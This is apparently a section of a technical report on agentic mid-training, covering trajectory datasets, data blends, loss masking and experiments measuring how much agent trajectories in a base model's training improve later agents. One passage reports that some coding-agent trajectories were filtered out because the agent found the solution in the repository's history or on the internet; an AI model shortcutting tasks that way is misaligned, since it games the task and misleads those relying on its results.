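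The K2-Horizon developers added more reasoning by giving a Qwen3.5 model each pull request and having it write a task description, the programmer's supposed thoughts before each commit or file, and a closing summary. They placed this text around the real code, producing 14.6 million documents totaling 181 billion tokens.

Both reconstructions are built from the finished change, so the imaginary developer always opens the right files and never runs a test that fails. The daVinci-Dev team recognized this problem and added 3.1 billion tokens from agents working in real repositories, with actual test results and error messages, keeping both failed and successful attempts. The K2-Horizon team also turned pull requests into tasks for a Qwen3.5 agent, which produced 2.3 million trajectories totaling 70 billion tokens for mid-training.

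Mid-training on trajectories from real execution can teach a model an agent's incidental habits as well as its general skills. In all of those 2.3 million trajectories, the code was in a folder called /workspace, and the trained model kept looking for that folder in evaluations where it didn't exist. When a task didn't state the working directory, the model needed twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team varied the folder in the last stage of mid-training.

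Pull requests also make it harder to interpret "not agent-trained" in a model's lineage, because no obvious point separates a code change from a trajectory. Singhal and colleagues train NVIDIA's models to predict changes from the surrounding code and discussion, without invented thoughts. daVinci-Dev arranges the same kind of material in the order an agent would work, and K2-Horizon's version includes an agent's reasoning. This report counts the last two as agentic mid-training because their text is written to resemble trajectories, but another developer could reasonably classify them as code.

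### Leftovers from post-training

A company that already trains agents can use leftover trajectories from post-training for mid-training, and it has plenty of them, so it doesn't need to make special data. NVIDIA's leftover trajectories, for example, come from older teacher models or from tasks that don't suit its current post-training. Singhal and colleagues assembled over a million of them, containing about 30 million tool calls and 39.4 billion tokens.

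The collection covers more than ten harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools and run it as an agent), including OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. NVIDIA wanted this variety because skills learned from one harness transfer poorly to others. Most of the tasks are software engineering, but some involve search or general tool use. In an early snapshot of about 859,000 trajectories, 17% had one agent turn and about 14% had more than 50.

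NVIDIA filtered the leftover trajectories, removing those in which the agent found the solution in a repository's history or on the internet, along with unfinished runs, malformed calls and repetitive loops. These filters removed only about 1% of the snapshot.

Reusing existing trajectories makes agentic mid-training cheap because the company has already paid for them. Any developer with an agent product therefore has a reason to add its trajectories to the mid-training data for its next base model, whether or not it also builds a dedicated pipeline.

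### Two published blends

MidTool-Mix, the corpus that Jiang and colleagues built, contains 20.3 billion tokens:

| Source | Original text | Synthetic additions | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.4 billion | 4.1 billion | 42% |
| PDFs | 2.6 billion | 2.1 billion | 23% |
| Code | 3.8 billion | 1.5 billion | 26% |
| Native trajectories | None | 1.8 billion | 9% |

"Native" trajectories, which did not start from a document, come from the tool-definition branch, Agent World Model and a filtered NVIDIA dataset. The 9% figure understates the agent data in the corpus, because 11% of the web samples, 56% of the PDFs and 27% of the code samples also contain trajectories. That is about 2.2 million documents, five times the 420,000 native samples. Synthetic text makes up 47% of all tokens, although a good part of it is questions and answers.

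NVIDIA's blend has a similar share of explicit trajectories but surrounds them with much more natural data. In its largest run, of 500 billion tokens, the model saw the following:

| Source | Tokens seen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests and linked issues | 205.2 billion | 40.8% |
| Whole code repositories | 100.7 billion | 20.0% |
| Repeated pre-training data | 100.7 billion | 20.0% |
| Agent trajectories | 50.3 billion | 10.0% |
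| Other long documents | 25.2 billion | 5.0% |
| Code edits and file histories | 15.1 billion | 3.0% |
| Build and test logs | 6.1 billion | 1.2% |

The repeated pre-training data is meant to keep the model from losing its earlier abilities. The model was trained on 50.3 billion tokens of trajectories from a pool of 39.4 billion, or about 1.3 passes through the pool.

K2-Horizon's share may also be close to this. Its search, website and pull-request trajectories total about 187 billion tokens. If its largest model was trained on each trajectory once, they made up about a tenth of its 1.9 trillion mid-training tokens, and the virtual-tool data would add to that share.

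### Chat templates and loss masking

Developers format trajectories in different ways. NVIDIA uses its chat template only for trajectories, keeping each harness's instructions and tool definitions, and leaves the rest of the blend in natural formats. Jiang and colleagues use a plain chat layout without special marker tokens. The K2-Horizon team used three ways of presenting tools and three ways of calling them, so that the model would learn to read a tool's description rather than memorize one syntax. The daVinci-Dev reconstructions use headings or tags and look more like structured documents than chats. Searching a corpus for chat markers would therefore miss some of its agent data.

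NVIDIA also masks the tools' replies. In the weather example, it would set mₜ to 0 for the two forecasts. The forecasts would stay in the model's context, but the model wouldn't be trained to predict that Beijing will be sunny.

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the effect of masking tool replies by mid-training the same model twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the replies included in the loss and once with them masked. Both versions then received the same SFT. The version with masked replies solved 37.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other solved 27.5%. The team suggests that replies such as file contents and error logs are often long and noisy, and that learning to predict them may take capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. Each version had only one run, but the difference is far larger than the point or two that the team attributes to chance. Some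 other developers train on tool replies in the hope that the model will learn how its environment reacts.

Masking is also one reason to add trajectories in mid-training rather than earlier. Pre-training usually has no masking, so a model that saw trajectories then would learn to predict the tools' replies along with the agent's actions.

Token totals therefore overstate how much text a model learns to produce. In NVIDIA's data on code edits and file histories, masking leaves only about 60% of the tokens in the loss. The proportion for trajectories could be quite different, since it depends on the length of the tool outputs.

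### Why the share stays small

NVIDIA's small share of trajectories leaves more for RL to add and makes room for natural data. A model learns to connect code in distant files from whole repositories, and to keep track of a long series of edits from file histories.

The supply of trajectories is another limit, though NVIDIA doesn't give it as a reason. If trajectories had made up half of the 500-billion-token run, the model would have gone through the whole pool more than six times.

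It isn't clear that 10% is the best share, because Singhal and colleagues compared only one blend with trajectories to one without. They found that the trajectories produced most of the benefit. They have since expanded the collection to about 90 billion tokens, so later NVIDIA bases may contain considerably more of this data.

### How large is the dose?

Mid-training uses so much data that even a tenth of the blend can be about as large as a model's entire agent SFT dataset.

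| Data | Stage | Trajectories or examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 500-billion-token run | Mid-training | Over 1 million | 50.3 billion |
| NVIDIA, short SFT | SFT | About 430,000 | 33 billion |
| NVIDIA, full SFT | SFT | About 430,000 | 100 billion |
| Kimi K2 | SFT | Tens of thousands | No amount |
| MidTool-Mix, native part | Mid-training | 420,000 | 1.8 billion |
| K2-Horizon, pull-request tasks | Mid-training | 2.3 million | 70 billion |

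In NVIDIA's largest run, the model trained on 1.5 times as many trajectory tokens in mid-training as in the short SFT, and half as many as in the full SFT. These counts are fairly comparable because both stages compute the loss only on the agent's turns. For the smaller of NVIDIA's two models, the learning rate stayed at 0.00005 after a short warm-up in mid-training, while in SFT it peaked at 0.00002 and then fell, so each mid-training step could change the parameters more.

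The comparison with Kimi K2 is rougher. Moonshot's pipeline generated "tens of thousands" of examples, so NVIDIA's million trajectories are roughly ten to fifty times as many. Even if K2's examples totaled 1.6 billion tokens, which is a generous estimate, NVIDIA's model trained on about thirty times as many trajectory tokens before SFT began.

This rules out one defense of an inherited base, that agent data in mid-training is minor compared with "real" agent training. Singhal and colleagues intend mid-training to take over much of the learning that would otherwise happen in SFT, so that SFT can stay short. None of this means that NVIDIA's mid-trained base was a better agent than Kimi K2, since Moonshot selected its examples for success, while NVIDIA reserved its best trajectories for SFT, and K2 also had RL.

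A shorter run with the same blend includes less agent data. A 100-billion-token run would include about 10 billion tokens of trajectories, a tenth of the full SFT. A developer who inherits a base model therefore needs to know both the share of agent data and the length of the stage.

### Learning from finished agents

People wrote the code in the reconstructed pull requests, but finished models generated most of the other trajectories. GPT-5 models wrote many of MidTool's native trajectories, and GLM-4.6 wrote GEM's. A Qwen3.5 model carried out K2-Horizon's pull-request tasks, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 operated the websites. Teacher models also generated NVIDIA's mid-training pool, and GLM-5.2 generated most of the trajectories in NVIDIA's SFT set.

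Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation, so a base model trained on these trajectories is distilled from agents before post-training begins.

K2-Horizon's developers found that models they used to generate data often called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. In one snapshot of their synthetic data, 9.2% of examples mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that appeared nowhere in the instructions. The team now rejects such examples, because a model trained on them might react to instructions that its user never gave. During most of mid-training, however, the team used trajectories without checking whether the agent had succeeded, because it believed that even a failed attempt can teach a model to plan, explore and recover from errors.

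The lineage reading also misses distillation, because a teacher is not one of the checkpoints from which a model descends. Suppose the 20 billion tokens of trajectories in Fennel's base came from an agent that another company had trained with RL. Fennel could trace every checkpoint back to the start of pre-training and find no RL with tools, even though its base had learned to imitate that agent.

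## How much does agentic mid-training change the agent built on top?

A base model may have trained on more than a million agent trajectories before a developer downloads it. The cleanest test of how much this matters is to give the same agent fine-tuning to two bases that differ only in their mid-training, then compare the resulting agents. Several developers have run experiments of this kind. The mid-trained base usually produces a better agent, by a few percentage points on standard software tasks and by ten or more with some harnesses and small models. A base without trajectories can still become a capable agent, but it needs a lot of agent data later.

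### NVIDIA's three-way test

Singhal and colleagues started from a checkpoint of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any given token. They compared three versions:

- one with no mid-training;
- one mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's blend with the agent trajectories left out;
- one mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of the full blend, including trajectories.

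All three then went through the same SFT on agent trajectories, in a short version of 33 billion tokens and a full version of 100 billion. The team tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass. It also used SWE-bench Multilingual, with 300 issues across more programming languages, and Terminal-Bench, with 89 command-line tasks. Scores are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

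| Mid-training | SFT | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Without trajectories | Short | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| With trajectories | Short | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| None | Full | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | Full | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | Full | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

After full SFT, mid-training without trajectories added 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, while mid-training on the full blend, which included them, added 3.8. The trajectories account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points, although they made up a tenth of the tokens. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they account for 2.5 of the 3.7 points gained. On Terminal-Bench, the version mid-trained without trajectories did worse than the one with no mid-training, but a single task changes the score by more than a point, and the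 team considers the benchmark noisy.

Both mid-trained versions were trained on the same number of tokens, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Extra training or exposure to long documents could explain a gain over the version with no mid-training, but not the gap between the two mid-trained versions.

Chance could explain some of the 3.8-point gain from the full blend. Each version had only one training run, and the team warns that differences of a point or two may be random. Before a short RL experiment, the team scored the fully fine-tuned models on SWE-bench Verified again, with five attempts per task instead of three. The version with no mid-training rose to 61.2% and the one with the full blend fell to 63.2%, reducing the gain to 2.0 points. The real effect in this setting is probably between two and four points.

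### Longer runs, other harnesses and a larger model

NVIDIA's longest run reached 500 billion tokens. It started from a different checkpoint of the same model, one that had already gone through a long-document training stage. The table shows scores after full SFT, including on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 issues.

| Mid-training tokens | Of which trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
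|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 billion | About 10 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 200 billion | About 20 billion | 64.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| 300 billion | About 30 billion | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500 billion | About 50 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

Nearly all of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came in the first 100 billion tokens, while the gain on Multilingual kept growing, to 7.0 points. NVIDIA has no version trained for this long without trajectories, so it's unclear how much of the 7.0 points came from the trajectories.

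Some of the improvement came from using fewer tokens rather than from solving harder problems. Without mid-training, the agent failed 4.1% of its SWE-bench Pro attempts because it filled its 256,000-token context window. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, that share fell to 0.6%. If the attempts that no longer ran out of context succeeded about as often as the rest, they would account for a little over one point of the 3.5-point gain.

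All the SWE-bench scores so far come from the OpenHands harness, where the effect is small. Singhal and colleagues also ran the three versions from their first experiment, after full SFT, in five other harnesses. The average scores across those five on SWE-bench Verified were 45.8% with no mid-training, 47.8% with mid-training but no trajectories, and 59.0% with the full blend. In OpenAI's Codex harness, the full blend raised the score from 42.1% to 61.1%.

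Familiarity probably explains some of this, since Codex sessions make up a large part of NVIDIA's trajectory collection. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the score in Claude Code rose by 14.9 points even though that harness accounted for only about 1% of the trajectories in an early snapshot of the collection. The team cannot tell whether the variety of harnesses mattered or trajectories from a single one would have worked as well. Either way, a downstream developer whose customers use many harnesses could inherit a much larger benefit than the OpenHands scores suggest.

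In the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, the effect varied by benchmark. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and full SFT, the model rose from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, which consists of long, original engineering tasks, and from 61.8% to 64.8% on BrowseComp, which requires difficult web searches. It gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, where scores vary by about a point from run to run, and lost 2.1 on SWE-bench Pro. This experiment also had no version without trajectories.

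### MidTool and small models

Jiang and colleagues found larger effects in smaller models. They mid-trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on the 20.3 billion tokens of MidTool-Mix, then gave these models and the original bases the same SFT on 100,000 tool-use examples. Some versions also had 64 steps of RL. Of their three benchmarks, BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-Bench has multi-step customer-service tasks, and MCP-Universe has tasks on real MCP servers. Each cell shows the score without MidTool-Mix, then the score with it.

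| Model | Later training | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | SFT | 39.73 → 50.25 | 8.54 → 12.23 | 13.20 → 18.66 |
| 4B | SFT and RL | 39.51 → 54.18 | 13.04 → 19.96 | 14.50 → 23.80 |
| 8B | SFT | 47.62 → 51.12 | 10.43 → 14.75 | 15.18 → 17.82 |
| 8B | SFT and RL | 45.79 → 55.12 | 17.63 → 21.31 | 15.67 → 25.16 |

The gains were largest on tasks that take several turns. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the 4B model rose from 15.5% to 26.6% after SFT.

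To test how much of these gains came from extra training of any kind, the team mid-trained the 4B model on 20 billion tokens of Dolmino, the general mid-training mixture that the Allen Institute made for Olmo 3. After the same SFT, that model scored 43.10 on BFCL, so about a third of the 10.5-point gain could come from good data that has little to do with tools. On the other two benchmarks, the model did worse with Dolmino than with no mid-training, so extra tokens can't explain the gains there. Longer context can't explain them either, because the team used sequences of at most 8,192 tokens in mid-training and up to 32,768 in SFT.

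Without the synthetic exercises and trajectories, MidTool's filtered documents scored 42.30 on BFCL, no better than Dolmino. So most of the improvement came from those synthetic additions.

The comparison after RL may favor MidTool-Mix because it includes Agent World Model trajectories, so the mid-trained models had already trained on tasks like those in RL. This overlap cannot explain the gains after SFT alone.

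The benefit did not extend to every skill. All versions scored zero on MCP-Universe's web-search tasks, and the 8B model did worse on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks with MidTool-Mix than without it. The search failure is probably due to the corpus's contents. Singhal and colleagues cite AgentFounder, Su and colleagues' Qwen-based model, as evidence that continued pre-training helps search agents.

### What mid-training leaves for RL to work with

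An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The measure pass@k gives the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts. For a single task, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This matters for RL, which reinforces successful attempts and so needs some successes to start from. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each task during RL, as in Jiang and colleagues' work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 56%. A small improvement in a skill that rarely works can therefore give RL many more successes to learn from.

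Meituan, a Chinese technology company, gives this as its reason for adding agent trajectories before RL. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model and compares Meituan's old mid-training recipe with one that adds synthetic trajectories. The new recipe gave a higher pass@k on τ²-Bench. Meituan presents the result as a chart, and its discussion of the chart doesn't give the values or describe how the two models were trained afterward. The comparison supports the direction of the effect in a much larger model than the others, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

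NVIDIA's results support the same conclusion. After the 500-billion-token run and full SFT, pass@3 on SWE-bench Multilingual was 77.0%, compared with 72.3% without mid-training. Mid-training therefore enabled the agent to solve more tasks, as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve.

It is less clear whether RL later closes the gap. In NVIDIA's experiment, the mid-trained model kept its lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified after RL, but the RL lasted only 20 steps and used a single random seed. In MidTool's longer RL runs, the original base models started with much lower rewards and nearly caught up by the end, but they still scored lower on the benchmarks. RL apparently taught them the training environments without making them as able to handle unfamiliar tools as the mid-trained models.

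### Reasoning data without tools

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model with 80 billion parameters that the Alice AI Team at Yandex, a Russian technology company, trained from scratch. The last of the four training stages was for reasoning and agentic interaction, but the team's early experiments concentrated on difficult standalone reasoning tasks. This was close to a test of whether practice on hard problems, without agent training, can teach a model most of what an agent needs.

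The team compared a Qwen base with a checkpoint that had gone through this stage without tool-use data. It gave both the same "cold-start" training on agent tasks, a round of SFT that prepares a model for RL. The reasoning-only checkpoint did substantially worse than Qwen on most agent benchmarks. The team then added two kinds of tool-use data before post-training: trajectories from synthetic environments, and trajectories made from ordinary documents with Xu and colleagues' GEM method. The new checkpoint substantially narrowed the gap and equaled or beat Qwen on some tasks.

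Yandex also compared RL on bases with and without agent data, again after the same cold-start training. The base with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level. The company gives no scores for any of these comparisons, so the size of the gap and how much of it the tool-use data closed are unknown.

The Qwen model is listed as "Qwen3A-35B-Base", which is almost certainly a garbled form of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. That is the only 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in the report's other comparisons, and it has about as many active parameters as Yandex's model. Its lead over Yandex's model is weak evidence that Alibaba included agent data in the Qwen3.5 bases, which is unclear from Alibaba's documents. But the two companies used different data throughout training, so Qwen's lead could also come from better code or technical documents.

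Yandex does publish scores for a different comparison, between the checkpoints before and after the whole final stage. Both checkpoints had the same cold-start training.

| Benchmark | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| VitaBench | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.0 | 54.2 |

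(VitaBench tests interaction with users and services, and DeepPlanning tests planning.)

Yandex credits the 23-point jump on SWE-bench Verified to its "reasoning stage", which covered 280 billion tokens and was designed for both reasoning and agent data. Reasoning problems, tool-use trajectories and the additional training itself could all have contributed, so the jump can't be attributed to either kind of data alone. Longer context is an unlikely cause, since the earlier checkpoint had already trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

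*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports much smaller gains from individual datasets. Software-engineering trajectories and related data added 3 points on a software evaluation and 7 on an internal proxy for it, and about a billion tokens of search trajectories added roughly 3 points on a search benchmark. If the software data added a similar amount on SWE-bench Verified, most of the 23 points came from something other than agent data. But the experiments may have used different settings, and several kinds of agent data together could add more than any one of them.

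### Is the inherited head start real?

The evidence that trajectories help is fairly good. NVIDIA got better agents when it included them, at the same number of tokens, and MidTool-Mix beat a similar amount of general data. Yandex found an effect in the same direction with a different model. Chance could explain any one of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the 11 points that trajectories added across five harnesses.

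Mid-training can also reduce the amount of SFT needed to reach a given score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, NVIDIA's mid-trained Lightning scored 56.8% after short SFT, slightly more than the version without mid-training scored after full SFT. On DeepSWE, the mid-trained Super scored 12.4% after short SFT, compared with 11.7% for the version without mid-training after full SFT. In these cases, mid-training helped about as much as tripling the SFT. It helped less on SWE-bench Verified, where both mid-trained models scored lower after short SFT than their counterparts without mid-training did after full SFT.

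Work on other coding models also suggests that mid-training reduces the amount of fine-tuning needed later. Singhal and colleagues report that Kimi-Dev was mid-trained on about 150 billion tokens of code changes and synthetic agent interactions, and then needed far fewer SFT tokens than the original base to reach the same performance. *daVinci-Dev* matched Kimi-Dev with less than half as many mid-training tokens, using data arranged in the order an agent works. This suggests that the form of the data matters as well as the amount, though the two projects' recipes also differed in other ways.

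The benefit may come from the extra trajectories rather than from adding them during mid-training. NVIDIA did not test moving the same trajectories into SFT, where they might have helped just as much, or using the mid-training tokens for a longer SFT. The distinction makes no practical difference to a downstream developer, because the maker of the base model has already done the training.

Inherited agent data can also lower an agent's performance. When Jiang and colleagues added only the native trajectories to MidTool's filtered documents, the 4B model improved on BFCL, but its τ²-Bench score fell to 4.23, half its score without mid-training. NVIDIA's mistake of training on tool replies, described in the previous section, lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by about ten points, more than adding trajectories raised it in the same harness.

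Agentic mid-training can also weaken other skills. At the learning rate NVIDIA chose for Lightning, 100 billion tokens of mid-training cut the base model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 79.7% to 61.7%. At a fifth of that rate, the score fell only to 78.8%, but the agent gains were smaller. Fennel, the invented company that sells a mathematics assistant, could inherit a similar loss along with the agent skill it didn't want, though its own training on worked proofs might repair the damage.

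### Can a base without trajectories catch up?

In OpenHands, full SFT nearly makes up for skipping mid-training. Lightning with no mid-training reached 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified after full SFT, which is 94% of its score with the full mid-training blend. Super reached 72.9% without mid-training, within 1.5 points of the mid-trained version. NVIDIA notes that its pre-training data contains almost no agent interactions, so these models learned most of their agent behavior during SFT. Yandex's checkpoint from before the final stage also reached 69.1% on τ²-Bench after cold-start training.

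Anyone with enough agent data can train a good agent from a base model that was trained without agent trajectories.

NVIDIA used a great deal of SFT, 100 billion tokens, yet a gap of 13 points remained in the five other harnesses. Full SFT was close to saturation, so more passes over the same data would add little. New kinds of trajectories or a long RL run might close the gap, but NVIDIA tested neither.

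Small models with a modest amount of SFT remained weak with or without mid-training. MidTool's 4B model solved about 9% of τ²-Bench tasks with SFT alone and about 12% with mid-training before SFT, a large relative gain that still doesn't produce a dependable agent.

These experiments all end with training on agent tasks, so they measure how much trajectories help a developer who wants an agent. Fennel did no such training, and its model could have much less usable skill than any of the agents tested here. The results also don't show that Fennel's base gave its model no skill, since later agent training can hide a difference that would otherwise be obvious.

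### Why small models and short fine-tuning show larger effects

Mid-training and SFT partly teach the same things, so the value of one depends on how much there is of the other. As a rough model, suppose that agent skill grows with the logarithm of the total number of trajectory tokens, M from mid-training and S from SFT. The gain from mid-training is then proportional to

log(M + S) − log(S) = log(1 + M/S).

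Short SFT tends to exaggerate the gain from agentic mid-training, but there are clear exceptions. With NVIDIA's 10 billion trajectory tokens in mid-training, extending SFT from 33 billion tokens to 100 billion should cut the gain by almost two-thirds. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual fell by more than half, from 8.2 points to 3.7, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.8 to 3.8, and the gain on BrowseComp with the larger model stayed at 3.0. The exceptions may arise because some skills from mid-training only become useful once SFT has taught the model to finish a task.

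The same reasoning helps explain MidTool's larger gains. Its 100,000 SFT examples could contain at most about 3.3 billion tokens per pass, while MidTool-Mix had about 9.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, much of it tool-use exercises. So most of MidTool's tool-use training came from mid-training, while most of it came from SFT in NVIDIA's 100-billion-token run.

Low scores also leave more room for improvement. A model that already solves 73% of a benchmark has fewer tasks left to solve, and those are usually the hardest. Comparing odds of success instead of percentage points partly corrects for this. MidTool-Mix raised the 4B model's odds on BFCL by about 53% after SFT and the 8B model's by about 15%. NVIDIA's full blend raised Lightning's odds on SWE-bench Verified by about 17%. The 4B gain is still clearly the largest, but the 8B gain no longer looks larger than NVIDIA's.

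The evidence that the effect fades as models grow is weak. After RL, MidTool's gain on MCP-Universe was about the same for the 8B model as for the 4B. NVIDIA trained its larger model at a fifth of the learning rate and for fewer tokens, which could have weakened the effect by itself. Super also gained most on DeepSWE, where it had the most room to improve, so the benefit in larger models may appear on harder tasks.

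Finally, the untreated bases may already have been trained on some agent data. NVIDIA knows its own pre-training corpus, but Jiang and colleagues started from Qwen3 bases whose training data Alibaba has not released. If that data included agent trajectories, MidTool's results show the effect of adding 20 billion more tokens and understate the difference between a base with agent data and one with none.

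## Can tests on the weights reveal agent training?

Alibaba has not released the training data for its Qwen3 base models, so a developer who downloads one has only the weights to examine. Tests on the weights can address three questions: how much agentic skill a base has, whether its training data included agent transcripts, and which base a finished model descends from. The tests for descent are very good when both sets of weights are available, and the tests for skill are fairly good. There is no comparable test for whether the training data included agent transcripts, which is what a developer needs to know on the lineage reading.

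### Why bases fail ordinary agent benchmarks

The obvious way to test a base model's skill is to connect it to a harness and give it tasks. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA tested six base models this way on SWE-bench Verified in *Before They Can Solve* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and three Nemotron bases solved no tasks, although their finished versions solve between 38.8% and 80.6%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 20.2%.

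A zero on this test can't show that a base had no agent data, because DeepSeek reports agentic data in the mid-training of both V4 models. Bases fail because a harness requires each tool call in an exact format, and a base just continues the text it is given. When Yu and colleagues gave one base a plain-text transcript ending with a label that announced a tool call, it continued with prose 47.9% of the time. In more than half of those cases, it also made up the tool's reply or a new user message.

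Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. In a trial on eight tasks, writing the first characters of the call for the model raised the share of usable calls from 27% to 50%. Even 50% is too low for a long task if the harness allows no retries, because the chance of ten usable calls in a row is about one in a thousand.

Yu and colleagues think the Qwen base did better because it was familiar with agent-formatted text, not because it was better at coding. Its finished version ranks only fourth of the six. This result is a stronger hint of agent data in the Qwen3.5 bases than Yandex's comparison in the previous section, but still an inference from one model's score.

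### APTBench

Qin and colleagues avoid the harness by turning agent work into questions that a base can answer by continuing a text. Their benchmark, APTBench, has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on web research. The basic method is as follows:

1. Collect tasks that a person or an agent completed successfully.
2. Cut the record off after some step, and use everything up to that point as the context.
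3. Take the plan or command that actually came next as the correct answer.
4. For plans, add wrong options, which are either plans from later in the same record or versions that a language model has spoiled. For short commands, have the base write the command itself, and accept only an exact match.
5. Put solved examples in front of the question, usually three, so that the base can pick up the answer format.

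In one item, an agent is partway through fixing a bug, and the right answer is to rerun the script that reproduces it. The other options include correcting the return values of a particular method and checking whether other tests might be affected, which both come from later steps. The prompt ends with an opening parenthesis, and the base model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. A base model trained on thousands of debugging sessions should get this right, but so might one trained only on programming tutorials, since rerunning a failing script after a change is ordinary practice.

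Another item is less convincing. The prompt contains a plan for setting up a research project and the commands run so far, which end by installing two Python packages. The correct next command installs a third, requests, which the plan never mentions. A base that had memorized the project's instructions would get this right, but a skilled engineer could only guess.

These are the average scores for the four families:

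| Base | Agent data in the base? | Software questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Not clear | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not clear | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not clear | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Yes | 41.9 | 51.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | Yes | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None known | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not clear | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K2 | Not mentioned | 52.6 | 53.1 |

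The scores don't match what is documented about agent data in the models' training. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 on synthetic trajectories, yet it scored below DeepSeek-V3 on both sets of questions and well below Kimi K2 on software. Its software average is low partly because it scored zero on writing the next command in a bug fix. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0 on that task, so the zero probably comes from a formatting problem. But even without that task, GLM-4.5 would average 46.0 on software, against 52.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and 55.7 for Kimi K2.

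Qin and colleagues nevertheless argue that training data is the main cause of differences between base models of similar size. For example, GLM-4.5-Air scored 20% higher on software than Llama 4 Scout, and Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B. They suggest that the stronger model in each pair was trained on data optimized for agents. Zhipu's report supports this for GLM, but Alibaba has published nothing that settles it for Qwen3-4B. Better code and mathematics data could produce the same lead, so treating Qwen3-4B's lead as evidence of agent data would be circular.

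### Do skill tests predict the finished agent?

Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on ten base models and compared the results with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was 0.94 for the software questions and 0.96 for the research questions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten models, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.77 to 0.99 for the first figure. The web research questions predicted software performance about as well as the software questions did, which suggests that APTBench largely measures general ability.

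The questions have serious flaws. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice software questions and judged that 43.2% had no uniquely correct answer matching the key. Among questions about handling errors, the figure was 90.5%. One question has two identically worded options, only one of which counts as right. The scores can still rank models, since a stronger model may be better at picking the answer the question's writer intended. But a score of 50 doesn't mean a base model would choose the right step half the time.

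Their own method starts from a successful trajectory and reruns the task's tests after each code change to find the "decisive step", where the tests first pass. They then give the base model everything before that step and let it continue for up to three steps. With 32 attempts per task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base found a working fix for 83.7% of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks, none of which it had solved from a cold start. Kimi K2's base model reached 68.4% and GLM-4.5-Air's reached 51.0%. So a base model that fails in a harness can still have a lot of usable skill once it has a good example to follow.

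Nemotron-Ultra-Base also reached 83.7%, matching a base with agentic mid-training. It had seen almost no agent data, unless NVIDIA added some after pre-training. On the harder DeepSWE tasks, it scored well below the mid-trained base, with 26.7% against 45.8%.

Singhal and colleagues are more skeptical of such measures. They tracked four of them during NVIDIA's mid-training. All four improved, but the gains did not match the results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide the choice of recipe. One of the four, LoCoDiff, tests whether a base can reconstruct a file from its edit history. Lightning's score rose from 0% to 21.5% after 100 billion tokens of mid-training, and to 26.8% after 500 billion. Most of that gain came from training on edit histories. In a separate comparison, the score was 29.8% after 10 billion tokens of a blend that was half edit data, and 1.3% without that data. A base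 can therefore score well on such a measure because its training data resembled the test.

The two NVIDIA papers are compatible. Yu and colleagues ranked models whose final scores differ by up to 42 points, while Singhal and colleagues had to choose between versions of one model that differed by two or three points. A rough measure is good enough for ranking models that far apart, and perhaps for a company like Cursor choosing among other developers' bases, but it can't detect an effect as small as the one trajectories usually have on SWE-bench Verified.

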